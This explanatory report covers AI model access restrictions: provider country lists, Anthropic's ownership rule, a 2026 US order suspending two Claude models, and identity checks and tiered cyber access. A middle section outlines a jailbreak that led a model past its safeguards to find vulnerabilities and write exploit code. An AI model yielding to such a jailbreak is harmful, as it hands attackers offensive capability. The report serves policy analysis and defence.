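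A provider that combines these signals has to decide what to do when they disagree. Requiring all of them to point to a supported country would shut out many migrants and travellers, while accepting any one of them would make the ban very easy to get round. Anthropic can follow up access from an unsupported region with an identity check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). The location rule may then start to work like a nationality rule. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) offers some evidence of this, reporting complaints from Russian passport holders on Reddit, X and Telegram. The evidence on Chinese passports is mixed. EconoTimes reports that some users described closures after verification, while others said they could still use Claude.

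A provider can also leave a country off the list for years before enforcing the ban properly. OpenAI never included China, but Chinese developers used its API anyway. In June 2024 it told them it would start blocking API traffic from unsupported regions on 9 July. Chinese AI companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu, quickly offered to move those developers to their own models. Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, said nothing had changed for its customers in China.

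### Which countries the three companies leave out

The table compares Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?*, as of April 2026, with the June 2026 lists for OpenAI's API and Google's Gemini API.

| Country or territory | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Cuba | No | No | No |
| Venezuela | No | No | Yes |
| Afghanistan, Myanmar | No | Yes | No |
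| Central African Republic, DR Congo, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Libya, Mali, Nicaragua, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Yemen | No | Yes | Yes |

None of the companies explains why it blocks each country, but all three are American and subject to the same US sanctions and export controls. If one of them openly serves a country, US law probably doesn't forbid the others from serving it, though a company might hold a special licence or sell a different product there. The blocks on the 14 countries in the lower three rows are therefore mostly the companies' own choice.

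Anthropic is the most restrictive. It leaves out 13 countries that OpenAI serves, and nine of those had a UN sanctions regime in April 2023. In those nine, the Security Council had imposed asset freezes, travel bans or arms embargoes, mostly against named people and groups, whereas Anthropic excludes the entire population. Anthropic may have left these countries out because it feared fraud, was cautious about the law or expected to make little money there.

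People in places missing from Google's list may still be able to use the Gemini API, because Google advises them to try it through Vertex AI, its cloud service for businesses. The list is also a little odd, since it includes Heard Island, an Australian territory with no permanent inhabitants, but not Afghanistan.

US law explains only some of the nine exclusions that all three companies share. The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Access* attributes the exclusion of Iran, North Korea, Syria and Cuba to US export controls and Treasury rules. It is a weak source, but the United States has long-standing and nearly total embargoes on Iran, North Korea and Cuba. The explanation is at least partly out of date for Syria, because President Trump ended the main US sanctions programme against it in June 2025. Some export restrictions remained, and a company may have been slow to change its list.

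The United States has no comprehensive embargo on China, Russia or Belarus. Its sanctions on Russia make many sales illegal and others risky, so a cautious company might reasonably stay away. China is the clearest case where US law leaves the choice to companies, although Chinese rules require providers of public chatbots to register with the authorities. Anthropic attributes its regional restrictions to "legal, regulatory, and security risks" and doesn't say which risk applies to which country. Hong Kong's absence from all three lists is consistent with US export controls, which treat it as part of China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes. Those controls cover chips and other technology, but they don't require anyone to refuse a chatbot subscription.

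A ban can also cover part of a country. OpenAI supports Ukraine "with certain exceptions". Anthropic's list excludes Crimea and the Donetsk, Luhansk, Kherson and Zaporizhzhia regions, according to *Anthropic исключила Крым и новые регионы РФ из зоны доступа* (2026) by Life.ru, which receives Russian government funding. The United States embargoed Crimea in 2014 and the Russian-backed "republics" of Donetsk and Luhansk in 2022. The 2022 embargo did not name Kherson or Zaporizhzhia, so Anthropic may have added them itself. Internet addresses identify a user's province much less reliably than their country, especially near a front line.

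### Anthropic's ownership rule

Until September 2025, a Chinese company could get round Anthropic's ban by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore, which would have a genuine Singapore internet address, phone number and bank card. The Decoder reported that the Financial Times had found a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore that gave their parent companies access to American technology.

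Anthropic's announcement of 4 September 2025 barred any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported jurisdiction, wherever the organisation operates. It said this "includes" companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, so a company with a smaller stake held by such an owner can also be barred if the owner still controls it. Anthropic feared that states could compel such companies to cooperate, that subsidiaries would build products for foreign armed forces and intelligence services, and that they would use Claude's answers to train competing models (distillation).

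The rule covers customers who reach Claude through a cloud service as well as those who buy it directly. It could affect companies such as ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would reduce revenue by "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Anthropic had said that week that its revenue was running at more than $5 billion a year, so the loss would be roughly 5%. That is a lot to give up voluntarily, but the figure is the company's own forecast, and Anthropic had an interest in showing that it was making a sacrifice. OpenAI had already cut off its Chinese API traffic in 2024, although Semafor described Anthropic's decision as the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China. Anthropic's rule was new because it covered Chinese-owned companies in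 other countries.

Fourteen months later Russian media reported the same restriction as new. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) reported that from 12 November Anthropic would block organisations under Russian control from Claude's website, its API and cloud platforms. Sputnik added that the ban applied to all employees of a barred organisation, wherever they were. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) pointed out that the rule dated from the previous year. Meduza is right about the substance, because the 2025 announcement already applied to companies "regardless of where they operate". A revised usage policy did take effect on 12 November, but Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of its changes as clarifications.

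### The Treasury and Commerce versions

Anthropic's 50% threshold was already in use in US sanctions law. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of "specially designated nationals", people and organisations whose assets Americans must freeze and with whom they generally may not do business. Fenwick's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule* explains that OFAC's 50 percent rule applies the same restrictions to any entity that listed parties own by 50% or more. OFAC adds together the stakes of different listed owners but does not count control, so a listed person who controls a company with a 40% stake does not bring it under the rule. US AI companies must obey the rule, like other US businesses.

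The best known of the Commerce Department's own lists is the Entity List, which names foreign companies and other organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. These restrictions traditionally did not cover a listed company's subsidiaries, so a Chinese chipmaker on the list could try to buy through an unlisted subsidiary.

On 30 September 2025, Commerce closed that gap with its Affiliates Rule, modelled on OFAC's rule. It covered any company at least 50% owned, individually or together, by parties on the Entity List or the Military End-User List, according to Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025). On 10 November, the government suspended the rule for companies from every country as part of a trade deal with China.

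The Affiliates Rule is still not in force. In *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, the lawyers Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025) warned clients that it would return automatically in November 2026 unless Commerce took further action. Days before the deadline, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the suspension until 10 January 2027 in a rule titled *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). For now, the Commerce lists restrict only the organisations and addresses they name. Even if the Affiliates Rule returns, it will govern exports, and US law has not settled whether a model's answer over an API counts as an export.

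The November 2026 rule on remote access to advanced chips comes closer to Anthropic's approach. According to Morrison Foerster, it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The test doesn't use a percentage or a list of names.

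### Who is caught: two Singapore companies

Suppose two restricted companies based in Shanghai own 30% and 25% of a software company in Singapore, and local investors own the other 45%. A restricted Shanghai company also owns exactly 50% of a second Singapore company. "Restricted" means something different under each rule, so assume at first that all the Shanghai owners are on both the Treasury and Commerce lists.

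| Rule | Stakes of 30% and 25% | One stake of exactly 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury's 50 percent rule | Caught, because the stakes add up to 55% | Caught, because 50% is enough |
| Commerce's Affiliates Rule, if it were in force | Caught, for the same reason | Caught, for the same reason |
| Anthropic's ownership rule | Probably caught | Caught only if the owner has control |

The Treasury and Commerce results are simple arithmetic, but Anthropic's wording is more open to interpretation. It refers to "companies" in the plural, which most naturally means adding the stakes together, and that would put the first company over the threshold. But it doesn't say this explicitly, whereas the Commerce rule includes the phrase "individually or in the aggregate", according to JD Supra's *One-Year Suspension of End-User Controls for Affiliates of Listed Entities*. If Anthropic looked at each owner separately,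 neither stake would exceed 50%, and it would have to ask whether the two owners controlled the company together.

The second company falls just outside Anthropic's numerical test because its Shanghai owner holds exactly 50%, and the test requires more than 50%. The wider ban on foreign control could still apply. If the Shanghai owner appoints the chief executive and hundreds of small investors hold the other half, it almost certainly controls the company. If a Japanese manufacturer with equal voting rights holds the other half, each owner can block the other, and it is much less clear whether the Shanghai owner has control.

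Indirect ownership makes the calculation harder. Suppose a Shanghai company owns 60% of a Luxembourg holding company, which owns 60% of a Singapore company. If the Shanghai company is on OFAC's list, the 50 percent rule also covers the Luxembourg company, so its full 60% stake counts and the Singapore company is covered too. OFAC does not multiply the two stakes, which would give 36%, below the threshold. The Commerce rule works the same way. Anthropic also covers indirect ownership, but its announcement gives no formula. Its general ban on control should still apply, because the Shanghai company controls the Luxembourg company and, through it, the Singapore company.

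If the two Shanghai shareholders in the original example, a supermarket chain and a maker of accounting software, are on no US list, the Treasury rule no longer applies to the Singapore company, and neither would the Commerce rule. Anthropic would still treat the company the same way, because its owners have their headquarters in China. The three rules use similar percentages, but Treasury and Commerce use them to extend a blocklist of named parties, while Anthropic uses them to extend a country ban.

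### Why an ownership rule needs identity checks

The Singapore company passes every location check that Anthropic can make. Its staff are in Singapore, its phone numbers and bank cards come from there, and its billing address is correct. These checks don't show that Shanghai companies own 55% of it.

To apply the ownership rule, Anthropic has to find out which legal entity is behind the account and who its shareholders are. If a shareholder is another company, Anthropic has to ask who owns that company too, and so on up the chain. It must then work out where each owner has its headquarters, add up the stakes and judge who has control. Banks do most of this work when they identify a customer's beneficial owner under know-your-customer rules. The main difference is that a bank is looking for the natural person at the end of the chain, while Anthropic mainly needs to know which country the controlling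 companies are based in.

Exporters found the same task difficult when the law briefly required it. According to Fenwick, the Affiliates Rule caused problems for businesses that could not easily find out who owned their customers. Egan and colleagues advised companies to use the rule's suspension to address "ownership visibility gaps". An exporter can at least ask questions before a shipment leaves, but an AI provider that sells subscriptions online expects new customers to start within minutes.

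To extend the ban to employees, Anthropic would also need to know who each customer works for and who owns that employer. Someone who works in Belgrade for a Russian bank and pays for Claude with a Serbian card looks like any other customer in Serbia. When customers come through a cloud platform, the platform may hold that information instead. Resellers can also stand between a developer and its users. On 20 November 2026, OpenAI began to screen services that offer direct access to its models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026).

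Without these checks, an ownership rule is mostly a promise in a contract. That promise has some value because a large company with lawyers and a reputation is unlikely to build a product on a service it has no right to use. Anthropic was also able to estimate the revenue it would lose, which suggests it already knew or could guess who owned some of its larger customers. But a small company that doesn't disclose its shareholders has little to fear until Anthropic investigates.

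A country ban that stops at the border can be enforced using internet addresses, phone numbers and bank cards. A ban that also covers owners and employees abroad requires know-your-customer checks, so replacing it with individual decisions would take fewer new procedures than it seems. When Anthropic establishes that Shanghai companies own 55% of the Singapore business, it could also ask what the business does and what it wants the model for, though the answers would make no difference under the present rule.

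## The June 2026 US order barring foreign nationals from two Claude models

In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreigners from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later officials let approved organisations use one of the models again, and after 18 days they withdrew the order in return for better safeguards and closer cooperation.

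### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the general public and had strict classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen conversations and block requests that look dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards because Anthropic intended it for defensive cybersecurity, and only a small number of partners in a programme called Project Glasswing could use it.

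At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He told the company to apply for an individual licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a News Times reprint of Bloomberg's report. In US export law, the term broadly means anyone who is not a citizen or lawful permanent resident. The order therefore covered a French engineer on a work visa in Chicago, even if she worked for Anthropic, but not a French colleague with a green card. Lutnick also required a licence for exports to "any destination worldwide", so the order may have applied to an American on holiday in Rome. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

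Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that night. The order took effect at once and the company could not verify nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), written by lawyers who represented a customer that sued over the order. The usual location checks would not have helped much, because an Indian student in Ohio may well have an American internet address, phone number and bank card.

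The order targeted foreign nationals, but it became a ban on everyone, including Americans and US allies. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was evaluating the two models when it lost access to them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that the total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. On the first night, the 90-minute deadline and the threat of prosecution were probably enough to explain Anthropic's decision. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic had more leeway and could perhaps have readmitted customers who were able to vouch for their staff, but it did not. Reports that access returned on 18 June with nationality checks were wrong.

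### Two accounts of the danger

The order followed a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. It got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

The government has published no evidence, so its side is known mainly from officials' remarks. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, describing the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. On the day of the order, the news site Axios reported an official as saying that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened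 its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks (*Scoop*, 2026).

Anthropic answered that the jailbreak was narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same night, the company complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It later ran the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter urging Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

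Neither side disputes that the jailbreak worked, but they disagree about what should trigger a restriction. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) separates two tests. A government can restrict a model only if it adds to what an adversary could already do with other tools, or whenever it has a dangerous capability at all. Anthropic relied on the first test. Hoefer thinks critics underrate the case for the second, because a government cannot take a capability back once it has spread. That worry is stronger for open-weight models than for a hosted model like the one Anthropic switched off within hours, although switching it off could not recover what users had already learned or copied.

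Anthropic has the stronger case on the public evidence. It named the models it had tested, and anyone with access to them and to Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. The company also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's technical staff thought much better of the original Fable 5 than the order implied. But Anthropic ran the decisive tests itself, and officials may have had classified reasons they could not share.

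Some reporters heard of another motive. According to Semafor's *Exclusive / US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), US officials were concerned that Anthropic had released Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly meaning a South Korean telecoms company. Hoefer cautions that only one source made the related claim that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, and that Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with it. Even if officials did have this worry, they could have asked Anthropic to drop one partner instead of restricting nearly everyone in the world.

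### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which takes effect at once without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. Just Security explains that earlier letters had usually concerned particular buyers. Lutnick's letter instead named two products and covered almost any buyer.

He cited two legal powers. One allows licence requirements for items that pose an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but calls it unprecedented to restrict every foreign person on that basis, regardless of country.

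Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked whether the Commerce Department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law requires for controls on emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one for this kind of letter, according to S&P Global (2026).

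The deeper dispute is about what Anthropic would be exporting. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers three possibilities:

- The model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are the clearest case of controlled technology. But they stay on the provider's servers, so a control on them would affect foreign employees who handle them and leave ordinary users alone.
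- Some answers might count as technology if they contained information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. That would justify restricting dangerous answers, and a ban on all foreign use only if the model's filters could not stop them.
- Access to the running model might itself be an export. The order depended on this reading, and it is the hardest to defend.

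To apply the order to foreigners inside the United States, the government needed the deemed-export rule. That rule applies only when someone *releases* technology or source code to a foreign person. A Fable 5 user sends questions and gets answers but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2016 statement that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

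The essay expects the government to respond by citing distillation. If a foreign laboratory can reproduce much of Fable 5's ability by asking it enough questions, then giving the laboratory access may amount to handing over the technology. Anthropic could hardly dismiss this risk, because it has often accused foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, of distillation.

There are two replies. First, the bureau has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and a hosted model works in much the same way. Second, the deemed-export rule expressly leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the human-readable source code from it with a lot of work. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make sharing object code a release of source code, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation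 should make an answer a release of the model.

The object-code argument applies to the order only as it affects foreigners inside the United States, because the exclusion belongs to the deemed-export rule. For users abroad, the argument about cloud services is stronger. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought the bureau lacked that power.

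Distillation also requires a massive number of queries, so the risk of it may justify limiting or investigating very heavy users, but it is a poor reason to refuse a Canadian programmer a single prompt. Rozenshtein found the order's legal framework at least plausible on its face, but Commerce would probably have had the weaker case in court on the narrower question of access.

### The annex of 26 June

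Two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick sent another that allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Semafor, the annex covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

The annex replaced a test of nationality with a test of employment. A Pakistani engineer at a listed power company could now use Mythos 5, while a Canadian at an unlisted software firm could not. The listed institutions were all American, so nationality still mattered for organisations, but Anthropic no longer had to check each user's citizenship. It could set up accounts for about a hundred known customers and let each one identify its own employees.

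Unlike the UN's sanctions lists, the annex was an allowlist. Commerce named the organisations it trusted and kept the restriction for the rest. Lutnick reserved the right to change the names "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

A short list suited Mythos 5 because Anthropic had offered it only to selected partners. Anthropic had released Fable 5 as a consumer product to hundreds of millions of people, too many to name in an annex.

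### How the controls ended

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. It also promised officials earlier access to its most capable new models so they could test the models and their safeguards before release.

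The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Blocked requests to Fable 5 go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic admits that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The settlement replaced the order's restriction by nationality with a restriction on the content of requests, which applies to all users. Foreign users regained access, but Fable 5 became slightly less useful for programmers everywhere, including Americans, who had never needed a licence.

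Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft rates jailbreaks by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work an attacker needs to put them to use, and how easily others could find them. By putting added capability first, Anthropic built its own position in the June dispute into the proposed standard. The standard could still be sound, but a government worried about irreversible harm may want a different one.

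Lutnick kept the right to reinstate the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers object that the letter sets no criteria for reinstating it and doesn't guarantee notice, a hearing or an appeal. They had a client on the other side, but their description fits the passages of the letter that Reuters and others have quoted.

That client was Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. On 23 June it sued the government in Washington and asked the court to strike down the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority and that access to a hosted model was not a release. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No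 judge ruled on whether answering a prompt is an export, so Commerce could use the same theory again.

### OpenAI's staggered release and the rules since June

The administration took a softer approach with OpenAI. Before the launch of GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked the company to limit the model at first to a small set of government-approved partners. The US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

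OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June, the day of the Mythos annex, it opened a preview to around 20 companies (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)). It said this was not its preferred way to release models. CAISI ran further tests, and the general release followed on 9 July.

Officials insisted that this was voluntary. An executive order of 2 June had set up a framework for companies to give the government up to 30 days of early access, and it ruled out compulsory licensing. When Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" (Axios' *Scoop*, 8 July 2026). Yet OpenAI received the request within two weeks of the Anthropic shutdown, and Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate voluntarily.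 A company could legally refuse such a request, but doing so would carry considerable risk.

No second order like the one against Anthropic had become public by early December 2026. One could still have been issued, because Commerce sends such letters privately and a company might comply without announcing it.

The November rule on remote access to advanced chips requires data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership from Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, but it does not cover hosted models (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026)). Data centres that already supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in those places have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule does not require data centres to check the nationality of every engineer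 who logs in.

### Whether identity checks would have made the order workable

Anthropic could not have introduced know-your-customer checks on the evening of 12 June, so the checks could have helped only if the company had already verified its users and kept the results. After the order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to establish users' nationality.

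An ordinary identity check would not have been enough, because whether the order covered someone depended on their immigration status. An American driving licence is good evidence of who someone is, but foreigners living in the United States can hold one too. A French passport shows that its holder is French, but the holder may also be a lawful permanent resident, whom the order did not cover. Anthropic would have needed a US passport, a green card or some equivalent from each person, and an up-to-date record of any change in status. If the order did apply to Americans abroad, Anthropic would also have needed to check their location.

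Business customers would have been even harder to check, because Anthropic would have had to rely on each company to check its own staff and users. Some employers could check their staff, because the deemed-export rule already requires those that handle controlled technology to know which employees are foreign persons. But a firm that sells a chatbot to the public has no such records for its users.

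With all of that in place, Anthropic could have used identity checks to enforce the order, blocking foreign users while keeping Americans connected. But to be ready for one order that lasted 18 days, the company would have had to hold immigration records on a very large number of people.

The checks would not have made nationality a better test of danger. The reported weakness was in Fable 5's safeguards, and an American criminal could have exploited it as easily as a foreign one. A strict nationality rule would also have shut out the British evaluators and, as Rozenshtein warned, some of the Anthropic researchers needed to fix the problem.

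Legion's case shows how little a successful check could achieve. A routine review would have confirmed that Legion was a real American company with a lawful business. A more thorough one would have confirmed that some of its developers were Canadians in Canada, to whom the order would have required Anthropic to refuse access.

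## How an identity check for model access works

An identity check for access to an AI model has up to seven steps, most of them borrowed from banking. It usually starts with a photo of a passport or driving licence and ends with monitoring what the customer does with the model. Anthropic and OpenAI both run such checks in addition to their country lists. American, EU and British law does not require the two companies to establish who a user is before a model answers a prompt, though Chinese law requires AI services in China to verify their users.

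### From the passport to the prompts

For example, the founder of an eight-person security firm in Warsaw might want a model that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests. Other companies hire her firm to look for weaknesses in their systems. She is Belarusian and has lived in Poland for years.

She starts by photographing an identity document. Both Anthropic and OpenAI require the physical original and reject scans and screenshots. Software reads the name, date of birth and expiry date and looks for signs of tampering. If the document is genuine, the provider learns that a government issued it to someone of that name. Most modern passports also carry a chip whose contents the issuing state has digitally signed, and a phone can check the signature. A valid signature is much stronger evidence than a picture, but the two companies ask only for images in their instructions.

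Her choice of document determines what the provider learns. Her residence permit and passport show her citizenship, but her Polish driving licence, like an American one, does not. OpenAI accepts residence permits but requires a document from a supported country, so her Polish permit should pass and her Belarusian passport should fail.

Next she takes a live selfie. Software compares her face with the portrait on the document and looks for signs that a real person is in front of the camera, not a printed photo, a mask or a generated video. A match shows that the document's holder was there at that moment, unless someone used a very good fake. It doesn't show who will use the account later, because she could lend or sell it. OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, so she can't verify many and pass them on.

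To check the firm, Anthropic asks for its legal name, address and business registration number, along with the ID of the person handling the application. OpenAI may compare the firm's details with official business or tax records and ask for proof that the applicant can act for the company. The firm's entry in the register shows that it exists but gives very little information about who types the prompts. That person could be any of the eight employees or, if the firm builds an app, any of its customers.

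A bank would now ask who owns the firm. Egan and Heim cite the US Treasury's definition of a beneficial owner, which covers anyone who has substantial control of a company or owns at least 25% of it. Anthropic's ownership rule is a different test. If five Moscow companies, each with a different owner, held 20% of the Warsaw firm apiece, nobody would reach 25%, so the bank would have to look for someone with substantial control. Anthropic would probably bar the firm because Russian companies owned all of it.

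Egan and Heim expected ownership information to be easy to get, since customers already give it to their banks. But a provider needs a register of owners to check what a customer reports, and registers have become harder to use. The EU's highest court ruled against unrestricted public access to them in 2022, and in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners. Anthropic's and OpenAI's published lists of what a business must provide don't include its owners.

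The provider can then screen the founder, the firm and any owners it has found against sanctions lists. The verified date of birth from the earlier steps helps with this. A clear result means only that no government has listed her. Most criminals have never been on a sanctions list, and a ransomware gang's newest recruit is almost certainly not on one.

The provider may now know exactly who she is, but it still has to decide what to let her do. It can assign her to a risk tier based on her work, her reasons for wanting the model and the damage she could do with it. A website and some published research are evidence that her firm does security work. Her promise to test only systems whose owners have agreed is harder to check, because most of those tests haven't happened yet. The promise is useful mainly because it gives the provider clear grounds to cut her off if she breaks it.

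Monitoring is the only step that deals with how a user behaves after approval. The provider can notice from the requests if a firm that applied to review its own code starts attacking a hospital's login page. But an attack on a bank looks much the same whether or not the bank hired the user to attempt it. A user who was hired would have a contract showing this, but the provider may never see it.

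### The checks at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic introduced its identity check in April 2026, and an outside company, Persona, runs it. A spokesperson said that it applied to "a small number of cases" of apparent fraud or abuse, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. Anthropic's help page also lists routine checks and attempts to use certain capabilities as possible triggers, so someone who has done nothing suspicious could be asked to verify their identity. Persona keeps the documents and selfies, which Anthropic can view when needed, for instance to review an appeal.

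OpenAI started a year earlier, in April 2025, with a check that organisations could complete to unlock advanced models and extra capabilities on its developer platform, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported. It now requires business verification, identity verification or both, depending on the product. An advertiser, for example, has to verify only its business. OpenAI also carries out a separate review for some models and programmes, so a customer can pass every identity check and still not get access.

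### Daybreak's standard, Blue and Red tiers

OpenAI's most developed system is Daybreak, its suite of cybersecurity products, which now includes Trusted Access for Cyber. On 10 August 2026, OpenAI added two tiers for approved users, Blue and Red, according to its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Blue is for everyday defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to attacks. Red is for advanced work such as authorised attacks on a client's systems and research into new vulnerabilities. Everyone else stays on the standard tier.

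OpenAI set out the access for each tier in November 2026 as follows:

| Models | Standard | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Usual safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Usual safeguards | Usual safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Usual safeguards | Usual safeguards | Fewer refusals |
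| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Customers who already had an older model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, can also keep it for now.

Red access allows far more than Blue. OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or getting round a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with the usual safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6 Cyber, available only with Red, completed 95.0%. Blue removes an outer filter that sometimes blocks ordinary defensive work, but the underlying model still refuses nearly all of the most dangerous requests. A criminal wrongly approved for Blue therefore gains far less than one wrongly approved for Red.

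An applicant for either tier may have to describe their organisation, its security skills and the work it plans to do. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Buying a subscription or signing a contract doesn't guarantee approval. Individuals must be at least 18, and since 1 September they have needed a hardware security key, a small device they must have with them to log in. The key makes a stolen password much less useful, but its owner can still give it to someone else.

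In August OpenAI said that both tiers were open to approved individuals as well as organisations. By November individuals could apply only for Blue, though a few had Red as an exception. OpenAI hasn't given a reason, but the most likely one is that an organisation offers more to check and more ways to limit the damage. It is listed in a business register and has an administrator who decides which employees get access. OpenAI also verifies an organisation's security setup before it can use GPT-6 Cyber, and API requests to that model must come from internet addresses approved in advance. A freelance researcher working from home can provide much less of this, even if she has a good record.

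Once an organisation is approved, its administrator enables Daybreak for particular employees or internal projects, and users generally have to select it for the task at hand. OpenAI therefore relies on the employer to know its staff, as the Commerce Department did when it let the organisations in its June annex use Mythos 5. If the Warsaw firm got access to Red, its founder would decide which of her seven colleagues could use it.

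She could use Daybreak on a client's systems with the client's permission, but she couldn't give the client a login. OpenAI forbids approved users to resell access, pass requests through for others or build Daybreak into a product for customers. Without these rules, one approved firm could give access to thousands of people OpenAI had never checked. OpenAI does let selected partners build the models into their own products and security services for clients, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Much of the protection then depends on how carefully those partners choose their clients.

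### Why the country lists are still there

None of these systems replaces a country list, as the hospital programmer's case showed. The checks can take access away from people in supported countries or give them a more capable model, but they don't admit anyone the country list excludes.

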